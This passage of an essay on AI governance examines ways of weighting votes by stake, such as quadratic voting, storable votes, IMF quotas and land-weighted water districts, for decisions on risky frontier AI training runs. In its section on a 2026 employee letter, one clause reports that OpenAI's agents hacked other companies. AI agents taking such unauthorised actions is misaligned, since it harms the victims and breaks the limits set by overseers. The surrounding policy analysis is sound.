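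If they had to pay, however, the farmer would be paying the investor not to endanger her. Nozick, considering a similar problem, thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety should compensate for the disadvantage if the activity is a normal part of life, as when they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive. He didn't think they owed anything to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette with other people's lives. Training a system that might kill everyone seems closer to Russian roulette than to driving. The Taiwanese engineer who loses her job because of a pause is more like the driver with epilepsy, since she was only earning a living.

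Compensation can create the same bad incentive as votes. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a dangerous project and expects to get $5 million back. If the government promises to pay her expected return whenever it stops a project, she gets $5 million either way and has no reason to avoid the most dangerous projects. Returning only her $1 million would remove most of the incentive, and returning nothing on investments made after a public warning would remove the rest.

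Payments can also reduce stakes before anyone votes. Christiano sees the welfare state partly as a way to lower workers' stakes, so that losing a job doesn't ruin them. If insurance replaced the year that the worker would lose, her stake in the run would fall from 1.4 years to 0.4, the same as the farmer's, and she wouldn't need extra votes. A guarantee that existing systems keep running through a pause would do the same for users who rely on them. No payment could compensate anyone for extinction, so the case for a vote on the danger remains even if the government fully compensates every other loss.

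### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, suggests that not everyone with a large stake in these companies wants to go faster. The employees published it on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies.

The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with the dangers and strengthen oversight. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for setting the pace of the whole field. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately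 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

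Two of the companies supported their employees. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools, including the ability to slow development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI said that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

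Judging by OpenAI's average stock pay, many of these people could become rich if AI companies keep growing. A financial stake shows how much a person could gain, but she may also think the danger is greater than her colleagues do. An engineer with the same 5 years to gain as the investor should support a training run if she thinks it adds a 1 percent risk, and oppose it if she thinks it adds a 20 percent risk. Someone who has already sold most of her shares may have less to gain, so she would oppose the run at a lower level of risk.

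Competition gives shareholders another reason to want a limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. Allowing for the danger, a shareholder gains 3 years if both slow down, 1 if both race, 4 if only her company races, and nothing if only her company slows down. Racing is better for her whatever the other company does, but she would still vote for a rule that slowed both, because it would raise her gain from 1 year to 3. She could therefore consistently vote for both her own company's next run and a worldwide limit on runs.

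The letter is weaker evidence that employees would give up money for safety. Signing it required little sacrifice, because it doesn't call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A shared limit might also benefit the leading companies by protecting their lead, though nothing in the signatories' comments suggests that they signed for this reason.

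Most of the signers' colleagues didn't sign the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signers with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the first day, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. The other 96 percent of staff at these companies may have disagreed with the letter, worried about their careers or never seen it.

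The signatories also disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter plays down the danger. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or at least 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about it in a similar way.

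Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to addressing who should decide. He wrote that democratic processes, rather than individual companies, should set the pace of progress, which they can't do unless companies tell the public more about what they are training and how risky it is. He didn't say whose democratic processes he meant. The letter is addressed to the US government, and one signatory, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, said he is a foreign national who considers an American-backed effort "existential" for the free world.

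## Quadratic voting and other ways to let people show how much is at stake

When officials estimate people's stakes, their estimates can often decide a vote. Quadratic voting needs no such estimates, because people decide for themselves how many votes to buy, and each extra vote costs more than the one before. The total price of v votes is v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Posner and Weyl propose that the government count the votes on each side and then divide the money equally among all the voters.

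### Why the price is the square

Suppose every vote cost $1 instead. Posner and Weyl imagine one person who would gain $1,000 from a public project and another who would lose $50. If each vote adds one percentage point to a person's chance of getting her way, a vote is worth $10 to the first person and 50 cents to the second, so the first buys a lot of votes and the second buys none. At a flat price, the person who cares most would get her way even if a hundred people each stood to lose $50, which together is five times what she would gain.

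Under quadratic voting, the first vote costs $1, the second $3, the third $5, and so on. Someone who values each vote at $16 will buy eight, because the eighth costs $15 and the ninth costs $17. Someone who values each vote at $8 will buy four, because the fourth costs $7 and the fifth costs $9. The first person cares twice as much and casts twice as many votes.

The general result needs two quantities:

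- u is how much a voter would gain by getting her way, in dollars.
- q is how much each extra vote adds to her chance of getting her way.

If she buys v votes, her expected gain is q·u·v and she pays v². Her net benefit is

q·u·v − v²

Each further vote adds q·u to her gain and about 2v to her cost, so she should stop when q·u = 2v, which gives

v = q·u / 2

If q is the same for everyone, each person's votes are proportional to u, which is how much she cares about the result.

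Under other pricing rules, people don't buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If v votes cost v³, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes. If they cost v to the power 1.5, someone who cared twice as much would buy four times as many. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, point out that only the quadratic price makes the cost of one more vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought.

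Posner and Weyl give an example with thirty people, ten like Anne, ten like Bruce and ten like Carla. Each vote adds one percentage point to a person's chance of winning.

| | Gain or loss | Votes | Payment | Refund | Gain or loss after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | +$1,600 | 8 for | $64 | $28 | +$1,564 |
| Bruce | −$800 | 4 against | $16 | $28 | −$788 |
| Carla | −$400 | 2 against | $4 | $28 | −$376 |

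For every Anne, Bruce and Carla, there are 8 votes for the project and 6 against, so it passes and leaves the three of them $400 better off in total. With one vote each, it would have failed by 2 to 1. Passing the project is the best result according to the theorem on weighted majorities, and nobody had to measure anyone's stake to reach it.

### When votes have unequal chances of mattering

The derivation assumes that q is the same for everyone. If Anne thought each vote added only half a percentage point to her chance of winning, she would buy four votes instead of eight, and the project would lose 4 to 6 even though her stake was the same.

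This can easily happen in a small group. Someone with extreme views knows she is about to buy a lot of votes and the others don't, so she and they disagree about how close the vote will be. Posner and Weyl say the error shrinks as the group grows, and that in simulations a few dozen voters almost always produced an efficient result.

Quadratic voting has a different problem in very large electorates. Suppose a result is worth $100,000 to a farmer, but each vote adds only one in 100 million to her chance of getting it. A vote is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, and by the formula she should buy one two-thousandth of a vote. If she buys a whole vote for $1, she is doing it out of duty, anger or hope, and the number of votes she buys will reflect those feelings more than her stake. The mathematics works best with many voters, but the assumption that people buy votes out of self-interest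 becomes less realistic as the number of voters grows.

### Money and credits

If votes cost money, quadratic voting gives rich people more votes. The investor who would pay 200 times as much as the farmer to avoid the same risk of death would cast 200 times as many votes.

In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) say that the quadratic price reduces the influence of wealth, since a dollar buys fewer votes for someone who has already spent a lot. This is true when people spend fixed sums, because spending 100 times as much gets only ten times the votes. But a richer person chooses to spend much more. The investor pays 40,000 times as much as the farmer to cast 200 times as many votes, and under the formula's assumptions she thinks the votes are worth the price.

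Posner and Weyl reply that the rich could not use such votes to take money from the poor. Suppose a law would take $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to everyone in the richest 1 percent. Each rich person would pay at most $49, which buys seven votes. Each person in the poorer half could buy half a vote for 25 cents, and since there are fifty of them for every rich person, they would win 25 to 7.

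This works because a dollar is worth the same to both sides. But the rich would pay more than the poor for a year of life, so a wealthy opponent of a training run would outvote the farmer as easily as a wealthy supporter would.

The usual remedy is to give everyone the same number of credits and let them spend the credits on several questions. Voters have no use for leftover credits, so a vote on one question costs them votes on another. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, include a derivation of the best way to spend them. If each vote is equally likely to matter on every question, a voter should cast votes in proportion to how much she values each one:

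votes on question k = √B × u_k / √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

Here B is her number of credits and u_k is what winning question k is worth to her. Suppose she has 100 credits and values winning on extinction risk at 8 and winning on jobs at 6. The square root of 64 + 36 is 10, so she casts 8 votes on extinction risk and 6 on jobs. These votes use 64 and 36 credits, which is her whole budget.

| Value of extinction risk | Value of jobs | Votes on extinction risk | Votes on jobs |
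|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 15 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 80 | 60 | 8 | 6 |

A budget shows only what matters most to each voter. The people in the first three rows have the same stake in survival but cast 10, 8 and 4.7 votes on it, so a retiree with nothing else to worry about gets more say over the danger than a worker who also fears for her job. The people in the last two rows vote identically, although one has twenty times as much at stake as the other.

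Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl, in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, explain that without money we generally can't find out how much people have at stake in absolute terms. They don't regard this as a loss, because they doubt that an absolute measure means anything when nobody pays. They aim to give everyone equal power, meaning that each person may set back other people's interests by the same total amount.

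This is close to the equal total that Goodin and Tanasoca wanted. Under their rule, the person who values the two questions at 8 and 6 would have 43 percent less say on extinction risk than the person who cares about nothing else. With credits she has 20 percent less, because spreading credits over several questions gives her more votes in total.

If extinction risk were the only question on the ballot, everyone would spend all 100 credits on it and cast 10 votes. Quadratic voting would then work the same way as one person, one vote, so it can't improve on an ordinary ballot in a separate vote on extinction risk unless that vote includes several questions.

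Adding questions to a ballot leaves fewer votes for the ones already there. Someone who cared equally about 39 issues could cast about 1.6 votes on each. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people and found that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the year. On a ballot that long, AI would probably get very few credits, and whoever wrote the ballot would decide its length.

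People might also save credits on questions that look settled. Suppose 90 farmers oppose a risky training run and 10 investors support it. Each farmer expects the run to lose, so she casts one vote against it and spends her other 99 credits elsewhere. Each investor casts 10 votes, and the run passes by 100 to 90. Casella and Sanchez concede that votes won't in general have the same effect on every question, though they suggest the differences may be too subtle for voters to notice. That seems plausible for close questions, but voters would more easily notice an overwhelming majority against a danger.

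Georgescu and colleagues also allow questions with more than two options and let people vote for or against each one. Casting 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third uses 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. This would suit a choice between training now, training after a year of tests and not training at all. However, the method doesn't always reward honesty. A farmer who most wants no training, but thinks that option can't win, may do better by putting more credits on training after a year of tests.

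### Storable and cumulative votes

Some simpler methods also let people concentrate their votes. *Storable votes* (Casella 2005) describes a committee whose members get one vote at each meeting and may save it for a later one. Casella had in mind the European Union, where a country might want to give way on small matters and have more say on large ones.

In Casella's simplest example of storable votes, two members meet twice. At the second meeting, each casts all her remaining votes. At the first, each should vote only if she cares about the matter more than she expects to care, on average, about the next one. By Casella's formula, if every strength of feeling is equally likely, storable votes give the pair 84 percent of the best possible improvement over tossing a coin, compared with 75 percent for ordinary votes. Casella notes that larger committees can do worse with storable votes, although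 gains are typical.

When people vote on several questions at once, storable votes work as bonus votes that can go to any question. There is no quadratic penalty for putting several on the same question, so in a large electorate a sensible voter would put them all on one. Casella and Gelman (2008) therefore studied a scheme in which everybody gets one ordinary vote on each question and a single bonus vote. They report that in experiments, as in theory, people cast more storable votes when they care more. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, found that the minority won in the laboratory about as often as the theory predicted.

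Cumulative voting is older. Casella describes it as giving voters who have to fill several seats a stock of votes to distribute among the candidates as they like. If people used it for policy questions, it would also have no quadratic price, so a voter who thought her votes were equally likely to matter on every question would put them all on the one she cared about most. The table shows each person's votes on extinction risk, then on jobs, assuming that nobody votes on a question that is worth nothing to them.

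| Value of extinction risk and jobs | 100 credits | Ordinary votes plus one bonus vote | 10 cumulative votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 | 2 and 1 | 10 and 0 |
| 8 and 15 | 4.7 and 8.8 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 10 |

With a bonus vote, the first two people have an equal say on extinction risk, which they don't have with credits. The third has half as much say, but always at least one vote. That guaranteed vote makes the bonus scheme safer for a shared danger than cumulative voting, under which someone with a great deal to lose may cast no votes on it.

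### Trials

Casella and Sanchez tested quadratic voting and bonus votes on four proposals that campaigners were preparing for California's 2016 ballot. The proposals concerned bilingual classes, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants took a position on each proposal and divided 100 points among the four by how important they considered each one. The researchers then randomly assigned about half to each method, and promised $250 to an organization working for any proposal that passed.

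Earlier surveys had relied on special software and a training video to explain quadratic voting, so Casella and Sanchez simplified it. A participant could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. Under the quadratic rule, each choice would use between 4 and 4.5 credits.

Neither method changed the result on any of the proposals. The closest contest was over immigration, where the quadratic vote was 124.6 to 124.4. The researchers then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from the answers for each method. They scored the results on a scale where tossing a coin gets 0 percent and always choosing the side with more points gets 100 percent.

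| | Quadratic voting | Bonus vote |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 98% | 85% |
| Score of ordinary majority voting in the same sample | 94% | 71% |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 30% | 35% |
| Share of those that left the group worse off | 31% | 11% |

These results are encouraging but weak. Both methods scored higher than majority voting, but the differences were not statistically significant. Nearly a third of the electorates in which quadratic voting let a minority win would have been better off with a majority vote. One problem was that 40 percent of participants chose the heaviest vote, though their points implied that only 24 percent should have. People who vote too heavily on a favorite cause get more influence over it than their stake justifies. The scores also take people's points at face value, so they measure how well a method reflects what people say matters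 to them.

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting too, in the spring of 2019, when they had 107 bills competing for limited money. Each member received 100 credits, as *Wired* reported at the time, and a bill on equal pay for women came first with 60 votes. The ballot was advisory, and nobody ran an ordinary vote alongside it, so it isn't clear that the method changed anything. Taiwan's government has let the public choose among projects in its Presidential Hackathon by quadratic voting, with 99 credits each. Nine votes for one project use 81 credits and ten would need 100, so everyone has at least 18 credits left for other projects.

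One trial concerned AI, though not its dangers. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) asked 114 American internet users how a language model should interpret political videos. The participants saw a model's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and with each other, and had 48 hours to vote on improvements. The researchers compared quadratic voting with voting in which each token bought one vote. They split the tokens equally among participants in some groups and gave four-fifths of them to a fifth of the participants in others, to imitate the advantage that early users of a technology often have.

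In those unequal groups, a favored participant had 16 times as many tokens as anyone else. This would give her 16 times the influence if tokens bought votes one for one, and 4 times under quadratic voting. Sharma and colleagues found that the voting method significantly affected the outcome, and that quadratic voting strengthened participants' sense of political equality. Some participants doubted that developers would carry out the result, and wanted government rules requiring them to. The study measured how fair the process felt to 114 people deciding a minor matter, none of whom had a livelihood or a life at stake.

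### Delegating a vote

People can also shift influence toward those with more at stake by delegating their votes. Under liquid democracy, which Germany's Pirate Party has used, people can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else. Ade, Michelini and Vigiani (2022), in *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy*, argue that this gives more weight to people with higher stakes, even though everyone starts with one vote.

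They assume that a person with more at stake works harder to find out which option is best for her. In their example, five people decide whether an airport should have one, two, three or four runways. Bob lives next to the airport and knows he wants one runway. Alice lives across the city and has ruled out only the four-runway option. Charlie and Eve have each narrowed the choice to two options, and Dylan has no stake and no opinion.

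Each person delegates to whoever is most likely to choose something she would accept, and if there is a tie, she picks the better-informed delegate. Alice and Dylan give their votes to Bob, while Charlie and Eve cast their own, so Bob has three of the five votes. If Dylan had been the group's only elected representative, he would have cast all five.

Ade and colleagues prove that under liquid democracy a person with a higher stake can always expect to end up with more votes, and that people with equal stakes can expect the same number. They call this proportionality, but it's a much looser standard than Brighouse and Fleurbaey's, since someone with ten times the stake might get only slightly more votes. The proof also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, which Ade and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

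On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a training run should go ahead, their model has only two levels of stake, one for people who have made up their minds and one for people who haven't. The investor and the farmer would count equally if both had decided. But knowledge is a poor sign of who has the most to lose in this case. A farmer who had never had time to read about AI would have the same stake as Dylan in the model, even though she could lose 40 years. She might well delegate to someone who understands the subject, and many of the people who understand it best work for the companies that want to train the system.

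### Extinction on a quadratic ballot

If a worldwide ballot on frontier AI used voting credits, voters would spend them on what they felt strongly about, so a frightening film could change the votes without changing what anyone had at stake.

Differences in belief would also affect the votes, as they did when officials weighted votes by each person's own estimate of the risk. The table assumes that everyone has 40 years to lose, values the question about jobs at 2 years, and has 100 credits.

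| Voter's estimate of the added risk | Votes on extinction risk | Votes on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.5 |

The person who puts the risk at 20 percent casts about 49 times as many votes on it as the person who puts it at 0.1 percent. If votes were weighted by their own estimates, the ratio would be 200 to 1. The budget also limits what anyone can gain by claiming to be certain, because someone who puts the risk at 20 percent already casts close to the maximum of 10 votes. But campaigners could change the result a great deal by persuading people that the risk is 5 percent rather than 1 percent, and every vote they gained for safety would leave workers with less influence over layoffs.

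Collusion worries Georgescu and colleagues most, because it lets people avoid the rising number of credits needed for each extra vote. Suppose a teacher cares only about extinction risk, a driver cares only about jobs, and each has 100 credits. Acting separately, each casts 10 votes on one question. If they agree to split their credits equally between the two questions, together they cast about 14 votes on each, and both are better off. A hundred people with a hundred different causes could raise the votes for each cause from 10 to 100 in the same way.

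Unions, churches, political parties or an AI company with thousands of employees could all organize this. A secret ballot would make the deal harder to enforce, since the driver could promise to share his credits and then spend them all on jobs. Georgescu and colleagues also mention earlier work by Weyl that found quadratic voting fairly robust against some forms of collusion. But ordinary ballots don't reward this kind of bargain at all when each question has its own vote.

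A person's protection would also depend on how many others shared her concern. Posner and Weyl discuss Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California after 52 percent of voters supported it in 2008. They assume that the ban was worth $6,000 to each of the voters who made up its winning margin, and that gay Californians would have paid $20,000 each to stop it. If each vote had a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, the first group would buy three votes each and the second ten. The second group would win despite having half as many people.

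Posner and Weyl acknowledge that the ban could have survived if the minority had been smaller or poorer. They answer that rights always need political support, and that minorities would get more of it under quadratic voting than under majority rule. That comparison is fair, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the farmer has a right not to be exposed to a risk of death without her consent, since that right shouldn't depend on how many people share her fear.

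Quadratic voting with money also pays something back to the losers. In the thirty-person example, Bruce lost $800 and got $12 more in refunds than he had spent on votes. Posner and Weyl think partial compensation is better than none and full compensation isn't practical. The refund would arrive before any catastrophe, so the farmer could spend it and might see it as a small payment for bearing the risk. But if eight billion people each followed the formula and spent a fraction of a cent, each would get back only a fraction of a cent.

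When people vote with credits, there is no money to return, and those who lose on one question are supposed to make up for it on others. Casella similarly points out that when one committee member uses extra storable votes today, the others have more influence at later meetings. If the training run kills everyone, the losers have no later votes in which to make up for it. If it doesn't, the farmer who used all her credits to oppose it has none left for the vote on how to share the profits.

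## Bodies that already weight votes by stake

Quadratic voting has had only small trials, but members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), company shareholders and landowners in some American water districts have had unequal numbers of votes for decades. The number each gets depends on recorded amounts, such as a payment or a land assessment, so nobody has to estimate how much welfare a voter stands to lose.

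### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF lends to countries that have trouble paying their foreign debts. Each of its 191 members has a quota that determines how much it must contribute, how much it can normally borrow and how many votes it gets. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota (Petróczy 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). The SDR is the IMF's unit of account and is worth a little more than a dollar. Members also get basic votes, which make up about 5.5 percent of the total under IMF rules and are divided equally, so each member gets roughly 1,450. The Pacific island of Nauru has 1,480 votes, nearly all of them basic, while the United States has about 830,000.

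The formula that guides the quotas gives a weight of 50 percent to the size of a country's economy, 30 percent to its openness to trade and finance, 15 percent to how much its foreign income and capital flows vary, and 5 percent to its reserves. The measure of variation comes closest to capturing exposure to danger, since a country with unstable income is more likely to need a rescue. But it counts swings in absolute amounts of money, so a large economy scores higher than a small one that suffers much more from them.

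Most IMF decisions need half the votes, but the most important ones need 85 percent. The IMF (2016) lists selling gold, changing quotas and expelling a member among them. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, so the other 190 members can't pass any of these decisions without it. No other country can block them alone. China, India, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Egypt, which have almost half the world's people, could together narrowly block them with 15.4 percent of the votes.

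Petróczy calculated each member's power with the Banzhaf index, which treats every combination of votes as equally likely. When a proposal needs half the votes to pass, the United States has 23 percent of the power, well above its share of the votes. When it needs 85 percent, U.S. power falls to 2.9 percent, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's. This makes the veto look worthless, because random voting would almost never produce an 85 percent majority, and any such majority would need nearly every large member. In practice, votes are not random, because governments talk beforehand. A proposal that only Japan opposes passes with 94 percent, while one that only the United States opposes fails.

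She finds that a threshold of 58 percent would bring members' power closest to their voting weight. The United States would then have 16.9 percent of the power. But decisions would be harder to make than under simple majority rule, since only about a quarter of the possible combinations of members could pass anything.

The IMF does not give people votes for having to live with a loan's conditions. In 2025 it agreed, at Washington's urging, to lend Argentina $20 billion in return for economic reforms, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*. Argentines had far more at stake in those reforms than Americans did, but Argentina has 0.66 percent of the IMF's votes.

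Countries don't get more votes for being more exposed to climate change either. GZERO Media reports that the IMF scaled back its climate work under American pressure and decided to fold its climate unit into a broader department, a decision the US Treasury welcomed in October 2026. Bangladesh, which faces serious flood risk, has 0.24 percent of the votes, about one-seventieth of the American share. The United States didn't need its veto, because the IMF wanted to stay on good terms with its largest contributor.

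Weights like these are hard to change, since a new distribution of IMF quotas needs 85 percent of the votes and the consent of any country whose quota changes. The governors approved a general increase in quotas in 2023, but in October 2026 the American treasury secretary was still seeking approval from Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. At the World Bank, which also weights votes largely by members' financial stakes, China has a share of about 6 percent, less than half of what the formula suggests, according to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*. American officials have resisted a larger share.

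### Shareholders

Companies usually give one vote per share. The standard justification is that shareholders get paid last, after workers, lenders and suppliers, so they gain or lose the most from a good or bad decision. This reasoning works fairly well for a decision about which product to launch. But the law limits a shareholder's loss to what she paid for her shares, so her votes reflect at most the money she could lose, even if the company's product kills thousands of strangers.

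A shareholder's votes can also exceed its financial stake. In 2004, the hedge fund Perry owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which another drug company, Mylan, had agreed to buy at a high price. Perry bought almost 10 percent of Mylan and used other trades to cancel out any loss if Mylan's shares fell. It then had a large say in whether Mylan should buy King, and nothing to lose if Mylan paid too much. Mylan and King later dropped the deal. Meta separates votes from money more openly, by giving some of its shares ten votes each.

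In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers also have a vote. They choose half the members of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The shareholders' side normally picks the chair, who has a second vote in a tie, so the workers can delay and bargain but not win alone. Workers at the company's foreign subsidiaries generally have no vote, and neither do customers or neighbors.

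### Votes by land

The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District in California stores and delivers water to about 193,000 acres of farmland. Only landowners could vote for its board, and they got one vote for each $100 of their land's assessed value. Landowners and residents challenged these rules, but the US Supreme Court upheld them by six votes to three in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973).

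The majority had reasonable arguments. The district did little besides manage water, and it charged landowners in proportion to the value of their land, so those who paid more had more votes. Only 77 people lived there, and most of them worked for one of the four companies that farmed 85 percent of the land. If voting had been limited to residents, the companies' employees could have decided what the landowners had to pay.

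In his dissent, Justice William O. Douglas described a flood in 1969. The district's board could have sent some of the water south to the bed of Buena Vista Lake, but it shelved the proposal, and the water in the Tulare basin kept rising. The largest landowner, J. G. Boswell Company, leased farmland in the Buena Vista lake bed, and flooding it would have interfered with the next season's crops. One resident whose house stood about 15 feet below the flood's highest level had no vote. Douglas thought everyone a badly managed flood could harm should have a vote.

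The company got its votes for its land in the basin, and on Douglas's account those votes helped it save a crop outside the basin. Assessed land value is a fair guide to who should pay for canals. But the proportionality principle weights votes by people's stakes in the decision itself, and land value doesn't measure what each person would lose if the board flooded one lake bed rather than another. With separate votes on separate issues, the district could have kept land-weighted votes on water charges and given residents equal votes on floods.

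Tulare Lake filled again in 2023, and farmers pleaded with county leaders to divert water away from their fields and homes (Los Angeles Times, 2023). In Valley Voice's *Ag giant, neighbors and authorities clash as Tulare Lake refills* (2023), a neighboring farmer accuses Boswell's managers of deliberately keeping the company's land dry at his family's expense. His accusation doesn't prove that this happened or that voting rules were to blame. But private landowners still largely manage floods in the basin, which is exempt from the flood control plans that the state requires elsewhere in the Central Valley, according to Water Education Foundation's *How powerful land barons shaped the epic floods in California's Central Valley*.

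The Court went further in *Ball v. James* (1981). The Salt River Project in Arizona gave landowners votes by the acre. It delivered water to 236,000 acres but also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people, including many in Phoenix. Someone with 200 acres had 200 votes, the owner of a house on a fifth of an acre had a fifth of a vote, and a tenant had none, although all three might depend on the project for their electricity. The majority considered the electricity a way to pay for the water and the project's function "peculiarly narrow". Justice White, writing for the four dissenters, objected to the "strained logic" of describing the supply of water and electricity to several hundred thousand people that way.

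In Salyer, weighting votes by land value at least suited most of what the district did. By 1981, the Salt River Project's work had expanded beyond what its voting rule suited, and the people who gained votes from the old rule had little reason to change it. A body for frontier AI could have the same problem if it started by setting technical standards, gave votes to the companies that paid for the work, and later began to decide how much danger was acceptable.

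### Separate majorities instead of weights

Some treaties require a majority within each of several groups, which protects people with different stakes without anyone having to measure those stakes.

The International Seabed Authority decides who may mine the deep ocean floor outside national waters. Its council has 36 member countries. Four seats go to large consumers of the metals found there, four to the countries that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to countries that export the same metals from mines on land and might lose business. Another six go to developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states, and the other 18 go to countries chosen to balance the world's regions.

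When the council can't reach a consensus, an important decision needs a two-thirds majority, and even then it fails if most members of any one chamber oppose it. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries in the remaining seats form a fourth. Three of the four investor countries can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want.

The Seabed Authority's council uses a different rule for mining applications. It must approve any application its expert commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members vote against it, including a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investor countries can therefore block a rejection. This is the reverse of the range rule for training runs, which required a two-thirds majority to take the riskier option. People who fish in the affected waters have no chamber of their own, though some island governments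 can speak for them.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Its members can vote to phase out the chemicals faster, and the result binds even those who voted against it. At first, a vote passed only if two-thirds of the members supported it and those supporters accounted for at least half of the members' total use of the chemicals. The countries that used the most therefore had the most say over how quickly everyone had to stop.

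In 1990 the members agreed to replace the test based on use with a double majority. A proposal still needs two-thirds overall, but also a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. About 50 members count as developed and about 150 as developing, so 25 developed countries could stop a proposal that all the others supported. The rule protects both the developing countries, which worry about the cost of new chemicals, and the developed countries, which would pay most of it.

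Neither rule gave countries extra votes for being in more danger, though ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer in Australia than in Norway. The treaty has still worked very well. Manufacturers found substitutes, richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch, and members have usually settled matters by consensus. So a voting rule that ignores exposure to a danger can still work if avoiding the danger is cheap. Avoiding the danger from frontier AI might mean giving up enormous profits, which would put much more strain on the rule.

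### How people judge weighted votes

*Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts* (Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell, 2011) reports two experiments on whether people accept votes that reflect stakes. In the first, 30 psychology students at Stockholm University voted on ten local issues, such as road tolls and cheaper transport for students. Each student voted in three ways: with one vote per issue, with ten votes they could move between issues, and with 100 votes to distribute freely. They rated each method from 1 to 10. Later, 28 of them rated how well each method's results reflected their opinions, without knowing which method had produced which results.

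| Average rating | One vote per issue | Ten movable votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How just the method was | 6.87 | 5.70 | 5.97 |
| Satisfaction with the method | 6.83 | 5.90 | 6.07 |
| How well the results reflected their opinions | 6.46 | 7.04 | 6.89 |

The students seemed to prefer equal votes when they knew the method and unequal votes when they saw only the results, but the first preference wasn't statistically significant and the second barely was. No issue passed under one method and failed under another.

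The second experiment tested votes that officials assign by stake. In it, 102 students at the University of Latvia ranked five ways of voting on a city construction project. The numbers are the votes each resident would get.

| Where the resident lives | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Elsewhere in the same district | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| In the rest of the city | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
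| Students' preference | middle | middle | lowest | highest | highest |

D and E, the two schemes that gave extra votes to the people most affected, were the most popular, with no significant difference between them. Equal votes for the whole city were no more popular than equal votes for the district alone.

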